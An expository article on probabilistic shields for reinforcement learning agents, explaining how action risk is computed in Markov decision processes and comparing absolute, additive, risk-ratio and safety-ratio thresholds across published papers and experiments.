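# Probabilistic shields with relative safety thresholds in Markov decision processes

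## How a shield computes the risk of an action

A probabilistic shield is a filter on a decision-making agent, usually a program that learns by trial and error. The shield uses a model of the environment to compute how likely each action is to lead to a safety violation, and it blocks actions whose risk exceeds a threshold chosen by the designer. An absolute threshold sets the same cap on risk in every situation. A relative threshold limits how much riskier an action may be than the safest action available, so the cap is higher where danger is unavoidable. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues proposed a rule of this kind in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020). Both thresholds apply to the same number, the risk of an action, and much of the argument over which to use is about what that number means.

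### The model and the agent

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a finite set of states with one initial state, a set of actions for each state, and a probability distribution P(s′|s,a) over next states s′ for every state s and action a. The next state depends only on the current state and the action. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a delivery drone on a grid. The cells are the states, the compass directions are the actions, and the wind makes the outcome of an action random. From one cell beside a building, the action "north" takes the drone north with probability p and into the building with probability 1 − p.

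A policy is a rule that picks an action at every step. It may pick at random and may use the whole history, but a memoryless policy depends only on the current state. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left to make, in which the probability of ever reaching a given state is a definite number.

In reinforcement learning, the agent starts without a good policy and must find one. It acts, receives the new state and a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less. To learn which actions lead to high rewards, it has to try actions whose consequences it hasn't seen. This exploration is the main reason for having a shield, since an agent with no data on an action has no grounds for avoiding it. A designer can penalize unsafe actions, but Könighofer and colleagues point out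 that this doesn't guarantee safety, even once the agent stops exploring and picks the actions it rates best. A shield can leave the reward unchanged and restrict which actions the agent can take.

The shield needs a safety property, which is a requirement that something bad never happens. Any violation of it shows up after finitely many steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples for a water tank: the level never falls below one litre, and the valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. The second property covers a stretch of time, but the designer can add a timer to the state so that the current state shows whether a violation has occurred. Standard constructions do this for safety properties in general. Without loss of generality, then, safety means that the system never reaches a bad state, and risk is the probability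 that it does.

### Minimum risk and action risk

Two quantities carry the rest of the theory. The minimum risk V(s) is the probability of a violation from state s if every later choice is the safest one. The risk of an action, Q(s,a), is the probability of a violation if the agent takes a in s and every choice after that is the safest one. Each follows from the other:

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′

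V(s) = min over a of Q(s,a), with V(s) = 1 if s is a bad state

The first line averages the minimum risks of the states the action may lead to, weighted by the probability of reaching each one. The second line picks the action with the lowest average.

The definitions are circular, so the values cannot be read off directly in a model with loops. The usual method, value iteration, starts with V = 1 in the bad states and V = 0 everywhere else, then applies the two definitions repeatedly. After h rounds, V(s) is exactly the minimum probability of reaching a bad state within h steps, where h is called the lookahead. As h grows, V(s) rises towards the minimum risk over an endless run. Könighofer and colleagues often prefer a finite lookahead, such as the length of the mission or the life of the battery, because an event with a small probability at every step becomes certain in the long run, and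 a shield with an infinite lookahead would then be almost as strict as one that tolerates no risk. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the lookahead.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) uses an MDP small enough to work through by hand. The paper labels the actions with Greek letters, which are replaced here by "direct" and "careful". The agent starts in s0, where direct leads to the bad state with probability 0.1 and to s1 with probability 0.9, while careful always leads to s1. In s1 the agent has the same two actions with the same probabilities, except that s2 takes the place of s1 as the next state. In s2 there is only one action, which leads to the bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise ends the run safely.

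Value iteration needs three rounds:

| Lookahead h | Q(s0, direct) | Q(s0, careful) | Q(s1, direct) | Q(s1, careful) | Q(s2, only action) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Further rounds do not change the values. The minimum risk V is 0.1 in all three states, since the safest course is to be careful in s0 and s1 and then take the unavoidable last step in s2. The risk of the direct action is 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19 in both s0 and s1. This exceeds the minimum by 0.09 rather than 0.1 because a run that has already ended in the bad state cannot fail again in s2. The table also shows that a short lookahead can miss risk. With h = 2, the careful action in s0 appears to carry no risk because the danger in s2 is three steps away.

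### What a model checker returns

For realistic models, probabilistic model checkers do this computation. These programs take an MDP and a formal property and compute the probability that the property holds. Two widely used ones are PRISM and Storm. In the query language that PRISM established, the minimum risk is `Pmin=? [ F "bad" ]`, where `F` means "eventually". Replacing `F` with `F<=15` sets a lookahead of 15 steps.

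According to *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), the model checker Storm answers a query with yes or no if the user supplies a bound, and otherwise with a number that is correct up to some precision. For many queries it computes a value for every state, and it can also return a memoryless policy that attains the optimum. The paper's running example is a children's board game in which the players sometimes choose which fruit to pick. On a model of the game with 22,469 states, Storm computed the players' best chance of winning as 0.6314 and returned the choices that achieve it.

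A shield uses the values for all states, because applying the first equation once more turns them into Q(s,a) for every action. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a Python library, built on Storm, that does this computation once before training and stores the results in a table. While the agent runs, the shield only has to look up the current state. The model is the computationally demanding part, so designers keep it small by leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. In the experiments of Jansen and colleagues, the fragment relevant to safety was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model.

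Value iteration approaches the true probability from below, so stopping early gives too low a figure. When Volk and colleagues computed the chance of winning a board game, loosening the precision from the default of 10⁻⁶ to 0.1 lowered Storm's answer from 0.6314 to 0.5815. Such an error hardly matters for a game, but a shield that underestimates an action's risk may allow an action it should block. According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), standard value iteration in popular model checkers gave only lower bounds until about a decade ago, with no sound rule for when to stop. The usual rule was to stop once the values had nearly ceased to change, which does not prove that they are close to the true values. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes a small MDP on which both PRISM and Storm gave an imprecise answer although the precision was set to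 10⁻⁶.

The remedy is interval iteration, which computes a second series of values that approaches the true value from above and stops when the two series are close enough together. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) notes that the ordinary method did converge fast enough to stay within the requested error on most case studies. However, a guarantee must hold in every case. Könighofer and colleagues ask for upper bounds on the risk wherever the exact value cannot be obtained, and the library of Pranger and Könighofer uses sound methods by default.

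### The classical shield and where it fails

The first shields for reinforcement learning did not use probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the environment as an opponent in a two-player game. The agent picks an action, the opponent picks any outcome that the model permits, however unlikely, and the opponent wins if the system ever enters a bad state. To solve the game, one starts with the set of bad states and repeatedly adds every state from which the opponent can force the play into the set, until the set stops growing. The remaining states form the winning region, where the agent can be certain to stay safe. The classical shield allows an action only if every possible outcome lies in the winning region. If the game permits the same outcomes as the MDP, this means allowing an action only when Q(s,a) = 0.

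In the water tank example, the tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and the valve must stay open for three seconds once it opens. Working backwards from an overflow, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. The shield guarantees that no violation happens as long as the model is right. It is also guaranteed to interfere as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could make a violation unavoidable afterwards.

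Both guarantees require a winning region. The three-state example has none, because V is 0.1 everywhere. No action has a risk of zero, so the classical shield cannot allow any. It also cannot rank careful above direct, although direct is nearly twice as risky, because it checks only whether an action might end badly. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield of this type does not exist where there is no safe action, and that in practice the designer has to lower the requirement.

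The classical shield is also too strict in states that offer a riskless action, because it then blocks every other action with any chance of a later violation, even one in a billion. Heck and colleagues observe that this may be most of them. A drone, for example, cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that behaves very erratically. Its sensors also fail now and then. A model in which they never fail is too optimistic, and one in which they fail whenever failure would do the most harm leaves the agent few permitted actions. The obvious solution is to assign probabilities to these events, but then someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

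### Lists of allowed actions and replacement of bad ones

A shield can restrict an agent to allowed actions in two ways. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen, lets it through if it is allowed, and otherwise replaces it with one that is. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced both types and call them preemptive and post-posed.

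The pre-shield leaves the final decision with the agent, but the learning algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions, as versions of several common algorithms can. A post-shield works with any agent, including one that is already trained and cannot take a shield into account. During learning, however, if the shield replaces the action the agent proposed, it is unclear which of the two should get the credit for the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss punishing the proposed action or crediting it with the reward the replacement earned. With either method, the agent may learn a policy that still contains unsafe choices, so the shield has to stay in place after training. They also suggest that the agent submit a ranking of actions, from which the shield takes the first that is allowed.

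*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) compared pre-shielding with post-shielding on systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, and the pre-shielded agents did better. But the pre-shield was present during training and the post-shield was added only afterwards, so the result may have as much to do with timing as with the form of intervention.

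The distinction between pre-shields and post-shields matters little for the choice of threshold. Heck and colleagues show how to convert either kind into the other. The pre-shield's list contains exactly the actions that the post-shield would leave unchanged, so a rule that sorts actions by their risk works for both.

### What the risk figure assumes

Q(s,a) is computed from the model, so it is too low if the model omits a danger or gives it too small a probability. A more precise model checker cannot correct this error. Könighofer and colleagues mention that a shield can keep an agent with a vision system out of states marked "collision", but cannot ensure that the camera's software classified the obstacle correctly.

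Q(s,a) also assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after taking a. The shield needs an assumption of this kind because it works for any agent and has no access to the policy, which changes as the agent learns. Most agents, though, try to maximise reward rather than minimise risk, and they will take a risky action again if doing so increases their reward and the shield permits it. Q(s,a) is therefore the lowest risk that remains possible after a, and the actual risk may be higher. In the three-state example, the 0.19 for going direct in s0 assumes that the agent is careful in s1. An agent that goes direct both times reaches the bad state with probability 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.19 = 0.271, although Q(s,a) is at most 0.19 for each choice.

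## The case for a relative threshold

The agent cannot reduce the risk in a state s below a minimum, V(s), so a shield can only influence how much an action adds to that minimum. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) therefore argued in *Shielded Decision-Making in MDPs* that the shield should compare each action with the safest one available, and they gave a method for building such a shield. The conference version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), defines the rule differently and includes a second set of experiments.

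### Why a fixed cap can leave nothing to choose

Jansen and colleagues point out that without randomness every state is either absolutely safe or unsafe. Randomness makes safety a matter of degree, which varies from state to state. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) uses the same rule because in some states every available action may carry a large risk, while in others the agent may have actions that are certain to be safe over the lookahead.

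Suppose a delivery drone can be in a windy gap between buildings or in open air. In the gap, flying north carries a risk of 0.30, hovering 0.32 and flying east 0.90. In open air, climbing carries a risk of 0.01 and skimming a roof 0.25. An absolute threshold of λ = 0.1 works well in open air, where it allows climbing and rules out skimming the roof. In the gap, where the difference between actions matters most, it rules out all three, so the shield does not distinguish flying north from flying east, which is three times as dangerous.

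Raising λ to 0.3 solves the problem in the gap but creates one in open air, where the drone may now skim the roof even though it could climb at almost no risk. An absolute threshold leaves at least one action in every reachable state only if λ is at least the largest V(s) among those states, so the riskiest state sets the minimum λ for all the others. A shield could instead allow any action up to 1.25 times as risky as the safest one. The effective cap would then be 0.375 in the gap, where the drone may fly north or hover, and 0.0125 in open air, where it has to climb.

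Blocking every action doesn't make the drone safer either, because the wind keeps blowing while the drone has no permitted move. Jansen and colleagues noted in 2018 that standing still can lead to a violation, so the designer can't count on inaction as a safe default. In the three-state example, s2 is an extreme case, because a cap of 0.05 blocks its only action, which has a risk of 0.1.

The obvious fix is to let the agent take the safest action whenever the cap rules out every action. Könighofer and colleagues describe this fix in their 2022 paper. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis that compares the two kinds of threshold, identifies states with no allowed action as the main downside of absolute thresholds and recommends the same fix. The agent then always has an allowed action, but the drone in the gap has only one. It has to fly north even if it needs to hover, at an extra risk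 of 0.02, to deliver the parcel. The remaining argument for a relative threshold is that an agent in a dangerous state should still be able to choose among the actions that are nearly as safe as the safest one.

A drawback of a relative threshold is that it allows larger increases in risk where the risk is already high. With the factor of 1.25, the drone may add up to 0.075 to its risk in the gap but only 0.0025 in open air. Anyone who judges safety by the expected number of crashes can object that an extra 0.075 is equally bad in both places. The objection applies to rules based on a ratio, and a designer who accepts it can set a fixed limit on the added risk instead.

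In 2020, Jansen and colleagues argued against an absolute threshold that is stricter than a cap on Q(s,a). Under this threshold, each action's risk is computed assuming that every later choice is the worst one, so the actual risk is no higher whatever the agent does later. The action is allowed only if this worst-case risk is at most λ. They object that the result may have dead ends and may restrict the agent too much. In s0 of the three-state example, the worst-case risk is 0.271 for direct and 0.19 for careful, so a cap of 0.15 would block both, although Q(s0, careful) is only 0.1. The objection about restrictiveness is thus weaker against a cap on Q(s,a), but dead ends can arise with either threshold.

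### From observed behaviour to a table of risks

The construction is for one shielded agent, called the avatar, and several others that nobody controls, called adversaries. In the arcade game PAC-MAN, the avatar is the player's character, which collects dots in a maze, and the adversaries are the ghosts that chase it. Jansen and colleagues also mention a taxi in traffic and a service robot among transporters in a factory. A graph represents the space, with nodes for positions and edges for the moves between them.

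The first step is to learn how the adversaries behave. The designer observes each adversary in small graphs and counts how often it takes each edge. Separate counts for every position of the avatar would require a great deal of data, so the method groups positions into zones as seen from the adversary, such as "near" and "far" or "north" and "south". If the adversary is at node v and the avatar is in zone c, the probability that the adversary moves to v′ is

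B(v′|v,c) = n(v,v′,c) / Σ n(v,w,c), summed over all nodes w that the adversary can move to from v

where n(v,v′,c) is the number of times the adversary made that move in that situation. If a ghost went north in 70 out of 100 comparable observations, the model gives north a probability of 0.7. Because the zones are relative, the designer can carry the result over to larger mazes. In 2018, Jansen and colleagues suggested using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability, to work out how many observations are enough. More observations do not help if the adversary pays attention to something the zones leave out.

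The second step is to build the MDP. A state records where everyone is and whose turn it is. On the avatar's turn, each edge leading out of its node is an action with a certain outcome. On an adversary's turn, there is no choice of action, and the next state is drawn at random using the probabilities from B.

The method is feasible mainly because the MDP leaves out rewards. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches PAC-MAN, but a full model needs a separate copy of every position for each arrangement of dots. A maze with n edges has 2ⁿ arrangements, because each edge may or may not still hold a dot. For the classic maze, Jansen and colleagues put the model without dots at about 10¹² states and the full model at about 10⁵⁰.

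Even 10¹² states are too many to check at once. The third step therefore computes the risk of each action over a short lookahead, 10 steps in the experiments. For each decision, the model checker Storm then needs only the states within 10 steps and can ignore any ghost too far away to matter. This reduces the problem to many separate models of about 10⁶ states each.

The rule also needs a short lookahead to have any effect in these examples, because the probability of a violation over an endless run is often 1 whatever the avatar does. If V(s) = 1, then Q(s,a) = 1 for every action, so every action is as safe as the safest one and a relative threshold blocks none of them.

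To save more computation, Jansen and colleagues treat the adversaries one at a time. If one ghost catches PAC-MAN with probability p and another with probability q, and the two events are independent, the probability that at least one catches him is p + q − pq. This is correct for a fixed route, but p and q are each a minimum over all routes, and the safest route away from one ghost may lead towards the other. The combined figure can therefore be lower than the true probability on any route.

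The shield keeps the resulting risks in a table, and the last step, applying the threshold, takes place while the agent runs.

### The rule and two results about it

The 2020 paper defines the risk-ratio rule. For a number δ between 0 and 1, the shield allows action a in state s if

δ · Q(s,a) ≤ V(s)

which gives an effective cap of V(s)/δ. The factor of 1.25 in the drone example corresponds to δ = 0.8. With δ = 1 the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. In s0 of the three-state example, direct has a risk of 0.19 and the minimum is 0.1, so the shield allows direct if δ is at most 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53.

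The definition changed between the two versions. In 2018, Jansen and colleagues applied δ to the probability of staying safe, which gives the safety-ratio rule and can lead to very different decisions from the 2020 definition for the same δ. The introduction to the 2020 paper describes a shield that blocks an action if it increases the probability of a violation by more than δ. Taken literally, this is an additive margin, and a high δ would make the shield lenient. But the same paragraph describes a high δ as strict, which fits only the formal definition.

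Jansen and colleagues prove two results about the shielded MDP, which is the original MDP without the blocked actions. The first is that the shielded MDP has no dead ends if the original has none. Every state s has a safest action a*, for which Q(s,a*) = V(s). Since δ is at most 1, δ · V(s) cannot exceed V(s), so a* always passes the test. An absolute threshold λ lacks this property because it does not depend on s, so it can exceed V(s) and block every action in that state.

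The second result is that every state has the same minimum risk in the shielded MDP as in the original. The minimum cannot fall, because the shield only removes actions. It cannot rise either, because an agent can still always take a safest action, and this policy attains V(s) from every state. Both results follow because the shield never removes the safest action.

The second result also means that the values of Q(s,a) computed for the original MDP remain correct for the shielded one. If the shield could remove a safest action in some later state, the designer would have to recompute them with the new restrictions. Because the shield never does this, the designer can compute each state separately, give different states different values of δ, or set δ to 1 for a critical moment, without running the model checker again.

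Neither result limits what the agent will do. In 2018, Jansen and colleagues claimed that any policy learned under the shield provably satisfies the safety constraints. In 2020, they dropped this claim and conceded that a series of bad choices may lead to a violation with high probability.

The second result also requires an infinite lookahead, which the experiments do not use. Suppose the agent can either jump, with a 0.01 chance of a violation and no danger afterwards, or enter a corridor with no way out and a certain violation after 20 steps. With a lookahead of 10 steps, the corridor has a risk of 0 and the jump a risk of 0.01, so V(s) is 0 and the risk-ratio rule blocks the jump for any δ above 0. The agent can still enter the corridor, so this is not formally a dead end, but blocking the jump raises the lowest long-run risk it can achieve from 0.01 to 1.

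Könighofer and colleagues list this kind of problem among the limitations of their 2022 method and recommend a lookahead longer than the number of steps between any two neighbouring decisions.

### Loosening the shield when the agent stalls

An agent can have a permitted action in every state and still make no progress. PAC-MAN might stay safe by moving back and forth in a corner while the shield blocks every route to the remaining dots. Jansen and colleagues address this with a method they call iterative weakening. The designer uses knowledge of the task to supply a measure of progress. If progress stops while the agent runs, the shield lowers δ by a set amount, which raises the effective cap and permits more actions. When the agent makes progress again, δ returns to its former value. For instance, in a state with V(s) = 0.1, lowering δ from 0.8 to 0.5 raises the cap from 0.125 to 0.2. This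 requires no new computation, because the risks stored in the table do not depend on δ.

The method's weakness is that it loosens the shield when the agent stops making progress, regardless of risk. PAC-MAN may be stuck because δ is too strict or because the ghosts surround the last dots, and a measure of progress does not distinguish these cases. If the agent remains stuck, repeated weakening moves δ towards 0, where the shield blocks nothing. Jansen and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a user-chosen safety level may limit this loosening, and that the lowered δ still holds as an overall guarantee. Their 2020 description of iterative weakening contains neither statement.

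The change of definition also causes a problem when V(s) = 0, because the effective cap of the risk-ratio rule is then 0 for every δ above 0. If an agent is in a corner that is perfectly safe over the lookahead, lowering δ therefore permits no more risk until δ reaches 0, when the shield allows every action. Under the 2018 rule, the cap in such a state is 1 − δ, so each reduction in δ permits a little more risk.

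The 2018 paper also has a more systematic method, which the conference version omits. The designer specifies which states the agent should be able to reach. If the shield makes them unreachable, at least one blocked action on each path to them goes into a "progress set", and the shield has to allow at least one action from every such set. An optimisation program then chooses which actions to unblock to minimise the total loss of safety. This method takes risk into account when loosening the shield, but the shield for one state may then depend on what the shield does in others, so the designer can no longer treat each state separately.

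### The PAC-MAN and warehouse experiments

The experiments, from 2018 to 2020, use a simple learning agent that estimates the value of each move in PAC-MAN from three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision with a ghost is imminent, and whether a ghost is one step away. The agent earns 10 points for each dot and loses 1 for each step. It gains 500 for clearing the maze and loses 500 if a ghost catches it, and either event ends the episode.

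In the second case study, the avatar is a fork-lift in a warehouse, which collects packages from the shelves and delivers them to the exit while other fork-lifts do the same. It earns 20 points for loading a package, 20 for delivering it, and a bonus of 500 for delivering all packages, and it loses 500 for a collision. The warehouse shield covers only the crossings closest to the exit, where traffic is densest, and Jansen and colleagues varied the number of crossings it covered.

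In both studies, the shield uses a lookahead of 10 steps and iterative weakening. The table gives the results over 300 training episodes. The win rate is the share of episodes in which the agent finished its task.

| Setting | Score without shield | Score with shield | Win rate without shield | Win rate with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-MAN, 9×7 maze, 1 ghost | −359.6 | 535.3 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
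| PAC-MAN, 17×6 maze, 2 ghosts | −195.6 | 253.9 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| PAC-MAN, 17×10 maze, 3 ghosts | −220.79 | −40.52 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| PAC-MAN, 27×25 maze, 4 ghosts | −129.25 | 339.89 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Warehouse, 2 crossings shielded | −186 | −27.6 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Warehouse, 4 crossings shielded | −186 | 303 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| Warehouse, 8 crossings shielded | −186 | 420 | 0.16 | 0.71 |

The shield raises the score in every row. With one ghost, it takes PAC-MAN from almost always losing to usually winning, though the ghost still caught PAC-MAN in about one shielded episode in six. In the warehouse, the results improve with the number of shielded crossings, although Jansen and colleagues report that shielding more than eight had very little further effect.

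With four ghosts, the agent did not win with or without the shield. Its average score still rose by about 470 points with the shield, because it survived longer and collected more. An average of 339.89 when every episode ends in capture means the agent collected at least 84 dots per episode, since it first has to make up the 500-point penalty. Jansen and colleagues attribute the lack of wins to the shield's 10-step lookahead, which is too short to keep PAC-MAN from being surrounded before it clears the maze. Treating the ghosts separately may also contribute, since the shield can then miss the danger of fleeing from one ghost towards another.

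The experiments provide limited evidence for a relative threshold because they compare the shield only with no shield at all. An absolute threshold would also have stopped PAC-MAN from walking into a ghost when it had a safe way out, and these results do not show how much of the gain it would have achieved. Jansen and colleagues do not report the value of δ either, and iterative weakening changes it during the run. The agent without a shield is also a weak baseline. Its features include ghosts only when they are very close, so it could never learn to plan 10 steps ahead, whereas the shield looks that far ahead from the start.

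The size of the effect is uncertain as well. In 2018, Jansen and colleagues reported a win rate of 0.08 without the shield and 0.52 with it for a 9×7 maze with one ghost. The 2020 figures for a maze of the same size, which required the same number of model-checking runs, are 0.04 and 0.84. The results for three and four ghosts are identical in both versions. The 2020 paper does not explain the change. In both versions, Jansen and colleagues claim that shielded learning needs orders of magnitude fewer episodes, but the training curves stop at about 300 episodes, so they do not show how many episodes the unshielded agent would need to catch up.

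The 2018 paper also reports results from after training, but for only 10 games per maze. In the 9×7 maze, the agent won one game without the shield and eight with it. Könighofer and colleagues later examined what such agents learn, using a two-player version of the computer game SNAKE and the same risk-ratio rule. Their shield computes the risks during the game, between decisions. Agents with a shield did better during learning in all cases, but in most of the experiments they learned less safe policies than agents trained without one. This was true even when agents received a negative reward for every action the shield blocked.

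## Three ways to write the margin

The margin in a relative threshold can be the difference between an action's risk and the minimum risk, the ratio between them, or the ratio between the corresponding probabilities of avoiding a violation. These versions produce different shields, but researchers have published more than one under the same name and letter. A designer who copies a threshold from one paper into a shield built from another can therefore get much more or much less protection than expected.

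### The formulas and their effective caps

The additive margin allows action a in state s if Q(s,a) ≤ V(s) + ε. The right-hand side is the effective cap, the highest action risk the rule allows in that state. The risk-ratio rule allows a if δ · Q(s,a) ≤ V(s), so its cap is V(s)/δ.

The safety-ratio rule uses 1 − Q(s,a), the chance of avoiding a violation after a. This chance must be at least ρ times the best one available, so the condition is 1 − Q(s,a) ≥ ρ · (1 − V(s)). Solving for Q(s,a) gives the cap:

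Q(s,a) ≤ 1 − ρ · (1 − V(s)) = V(s) + (1 − ρ) · (1 − V(s))

The table compares the caps for ε = 0.05, δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.95. With these values, the additive margin allows an action to exceed the minimum risk by up to five percentage points, and the risk-ratio rule allows up to twice the minimum risk. The safety-ratio rule requires an action to preserve at least 95% of the best chance of staying safe.

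| Minimum risk V | Additive margin, ε = 0.05 | Risk ratio, δ = 0.5 | Safety ratio, ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.069 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.145 |
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.43 |

The additive margin and the safety ratio give almost the same caps because 1 − ρ equals ε here. Their caps differ by ε · V, which is only 0.02 at V = 0.4. The risk ratio gives the lowest cap at V = 0 and V = 0.02, where the agent could be safe or nearly so, and the highest at V = 0.1 and V = 0.4, so it is loosest where the danger is greatest. The crossover is near V = 0.05.

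A threshold on the ratio of probabilities of staying safe permits the risk to increase by at most (1 − ρ) · (1 − V), which shrinks as V grows. The objection that a relative threshold allows larger increases in risk where the risk is already high therefore applies to a ratio of risks but not to this safety ratio.

With the risk ratio, the shield blocks nothing once V reaches δ, because the cap is then 1. Suppose the drone's best option has a 0.5 chance of ending in a crash and another option is certain to end in one. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows both. If ρ is above 0, the safety-ratio rule never allows a certain violation while a better option exists. The additive margin of 0.05 allows one only when V is at least 0.95.

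The risk ratio has an advantage when all the risks are small. If the safest action has a risk of 10⁻⁵ and another has a risk of 10⁻², an additive margin of 0.05 allows both, although the second is a thousand times as dangerous. The risk ratio blocks the second action for any δ above 0.001. A designer could also block it with a much smaller additive margin ε, but that ε might be too strict in a more dangerous part of the model.

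The conversion between the rules depends on V, so it can differ between states. The risk ratio gives the same cap as an additive margin of ε = V · (1/δ − 1). With δ = 0.5, ε is 0.02 in a state where V is 0.02 and 0.4 in a state where V is 0.4.

A single example may not be enough to tell which rule an author means. In the earlier drone example, all three settings allow flying north and hovering in the gap, and allow only climbing in open air. The results differ in s0 of the three-state example, where V is 0.1 and the direct action has a risk of 0.19. The risk ratio caps risk at 0.2 and so allows the action, while the other two rules block it.

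### When the agent starts out safe

Heck and colleagues tested a risk ratio and an additive margin on four models: a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone deliveries, and a device that has to serve requests before its battery runs out. In all four, the agent can avoid a violation with certainty, so the minimum risk in the initial state is 0. The risk-ratio shield then allowed no risky choice for any nonzero δ (δ = 0 switches the shield off) and behaved exactly like the classical shield.

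Where V = 0, the cap is also 0, so the agent may only take actions with Q(s,a) = 0. These actions lead only to states where V is also 0. The agent therefore never reaches the states where the risk ratio is lenient, and tuning δ has no effect.

The argument requires an unlimited lookahead, which Heck and colleagues use. With a lookahead of 10 steps, as in the PAC-MAN experiments, an action can have a computed risk of 0 and still lead to a state from which a ghost may catch PAC-MAN in exactly 10 steps. V is positive in that state, so δ begins to matter. In these cases, the risk-ratio rule differs from a classical shield only because the lookahead is too short to keep the agent out of danger.

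The additive margin does not have this problem, but Heck and colleagues found it hard to set. They tested each model with three run limits, or caps on the probability of a violation over a whole run. In the corridor, with an agent that pursues reward and ignores safety, the additive shield allowed 2% of the agent's choices under the two stricter limits and 73.5% under the loosest. The classical shield also allowed 2%. In the battery model, the additive shield allowed every choice under all three limits. In many models, it behaved either like the classical shield or as if there were no shield. This is probably because small models contain few distinct levels of risk, so a slight change in ε can admit a group of actions at once.

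### One letter, several rules

Jansen and colleagues switched from the safety ratio in 2018 to the risk ratio in 2020. They kept the letter δ, but the two ratios give different caps. For δ = 0.8 and V = 0.1, the 2018 cap is 0.28 and the 2020 cap is 0.125. With the same δ and V = 0.6, the 2018 cap is 0.68 and the 2020 cap is 0.75.

The two rules are easy to confuse. Jansen and colleagues describe the allowed actions as "δ-optimal" for a property φ. In the 2020 definition, φ is a violation, so the best action has the lowest probability of φ and the result is a ratio of risks. If φ were staying safe, the best action would have the highest probability of φ, and "δ-optimal" would naturally mean at least δ times that probability, which is the safety ratio.

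The prose of the 2020 version does not settle the matter. Besides the sentence that reads like an additive margin, the introduction says that the shield can pick the safest action in states where no action is safe enough with respect to δ. Under the formal definition the safest action always passes, so this fallback makes sense only for an absolute threshold. Jansen and colleagues also give the example of a taxi whose collision probability should stay within 0.5%. No single δ expresses this requirement, because a cap of 0.5% corresponds to δ = 0.8 where the minimum risk is 0.4% and to δ = 0.2 where it is 0.1%.

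Könighofer and colleagues kept the risk ratio in 2022, and Heck and colleagues also use it in their formal definition. But the introduction to Heck and colleagues' paper describes a shield that blocks an action if it increases the risk "by more than factor δ". Under the formal definition, δ is at most 1 and the permitted factor is 1/δ, so δ = 0.5 allows the risk to double. Heck and colleagues also call their additive variant a δ-shield.

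More recent work often uses an absolute threshold, even where it cites Jansen and colleagues as its model. In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues call an action safe if its probability of a violation is below some threshold, without reference to the safest action. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) present a method for explaining a shield's decisions to its users. They say they follow Jansen and colleagues, but they allow an action if its risk is at most ε, so ε is a fixed cap rather than an additive margin.

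The difference also affects the explanations. Rieder and colleagues call a state "dangerous" if every action in it exceeds the threshold, and their shield then allows only the safest action. Under a relative threshold, no state would be dangerous in this sense. They also write that setting the threshold below 1 lets the agent take some risks. That would be correct if the threshold were a required probability of safety, but under their definition a threshold of 1 blocks nothing and a threshold of 0 permits no risk.

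The Python library of Pranger and Könighofer applies an absolute threshold, δ, which the user has to supply. If no action passes, the shield that lists allowed actions falls back to the least risky ones. Their sample code sets δ to 0.05. In an experiment on a slippery grid beside lava, they used 0.01 and 0.001, and the choice determined how far the agent had to stay from the lava. They describe no relative rule, but a designer could apply one to the library's stored risks with a little extra code.

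| Source | Rule in the definition | Letter | Stricter when the value is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues, 2018 | safety ratio | δ | higher |
| Jansen and colleagues, 2020 | risk ratio | δ | higher |
| Heck and colleagues | risk ratio | δ | higher |
| Pranger and Könighofer | absolute | δ | lower |
| Rieder and colleagues | absolute | ε | lower |

The most dangerous of these differences is that raising δ makes the shield stricter in Jansen and colleagues but looser in Pranger and Könighofer. In another experiment, Pranger and Könighofer set δ to 0 so that an opponent could never catch the agent. In the 2020 definition of Jansen and colleagues, δ = 0 turns the shield off. Similarly, a designer who takes δ = 0.95 from a strict risk-ratio shield and enters it in the library gets a shield that allows a 95% chance of a violation. Readers can't infer the convention from the author list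 either, since Könighofer is an author of every work in the table except that of Heck and colleagues.

### Comparing two published thresholds

Comparing two thresholds starts with checking each formula, including whether its probability refers to a violation or to staying safe. The next step is to calculate V for the states of one common model and convert both thresholds into effective caps. Two thresholds are equally strict in a state if they allow the same actions there, even if their caps differ slightly. Comparing them only in the initial state can mislead, because the order of the caps may change as V rises.

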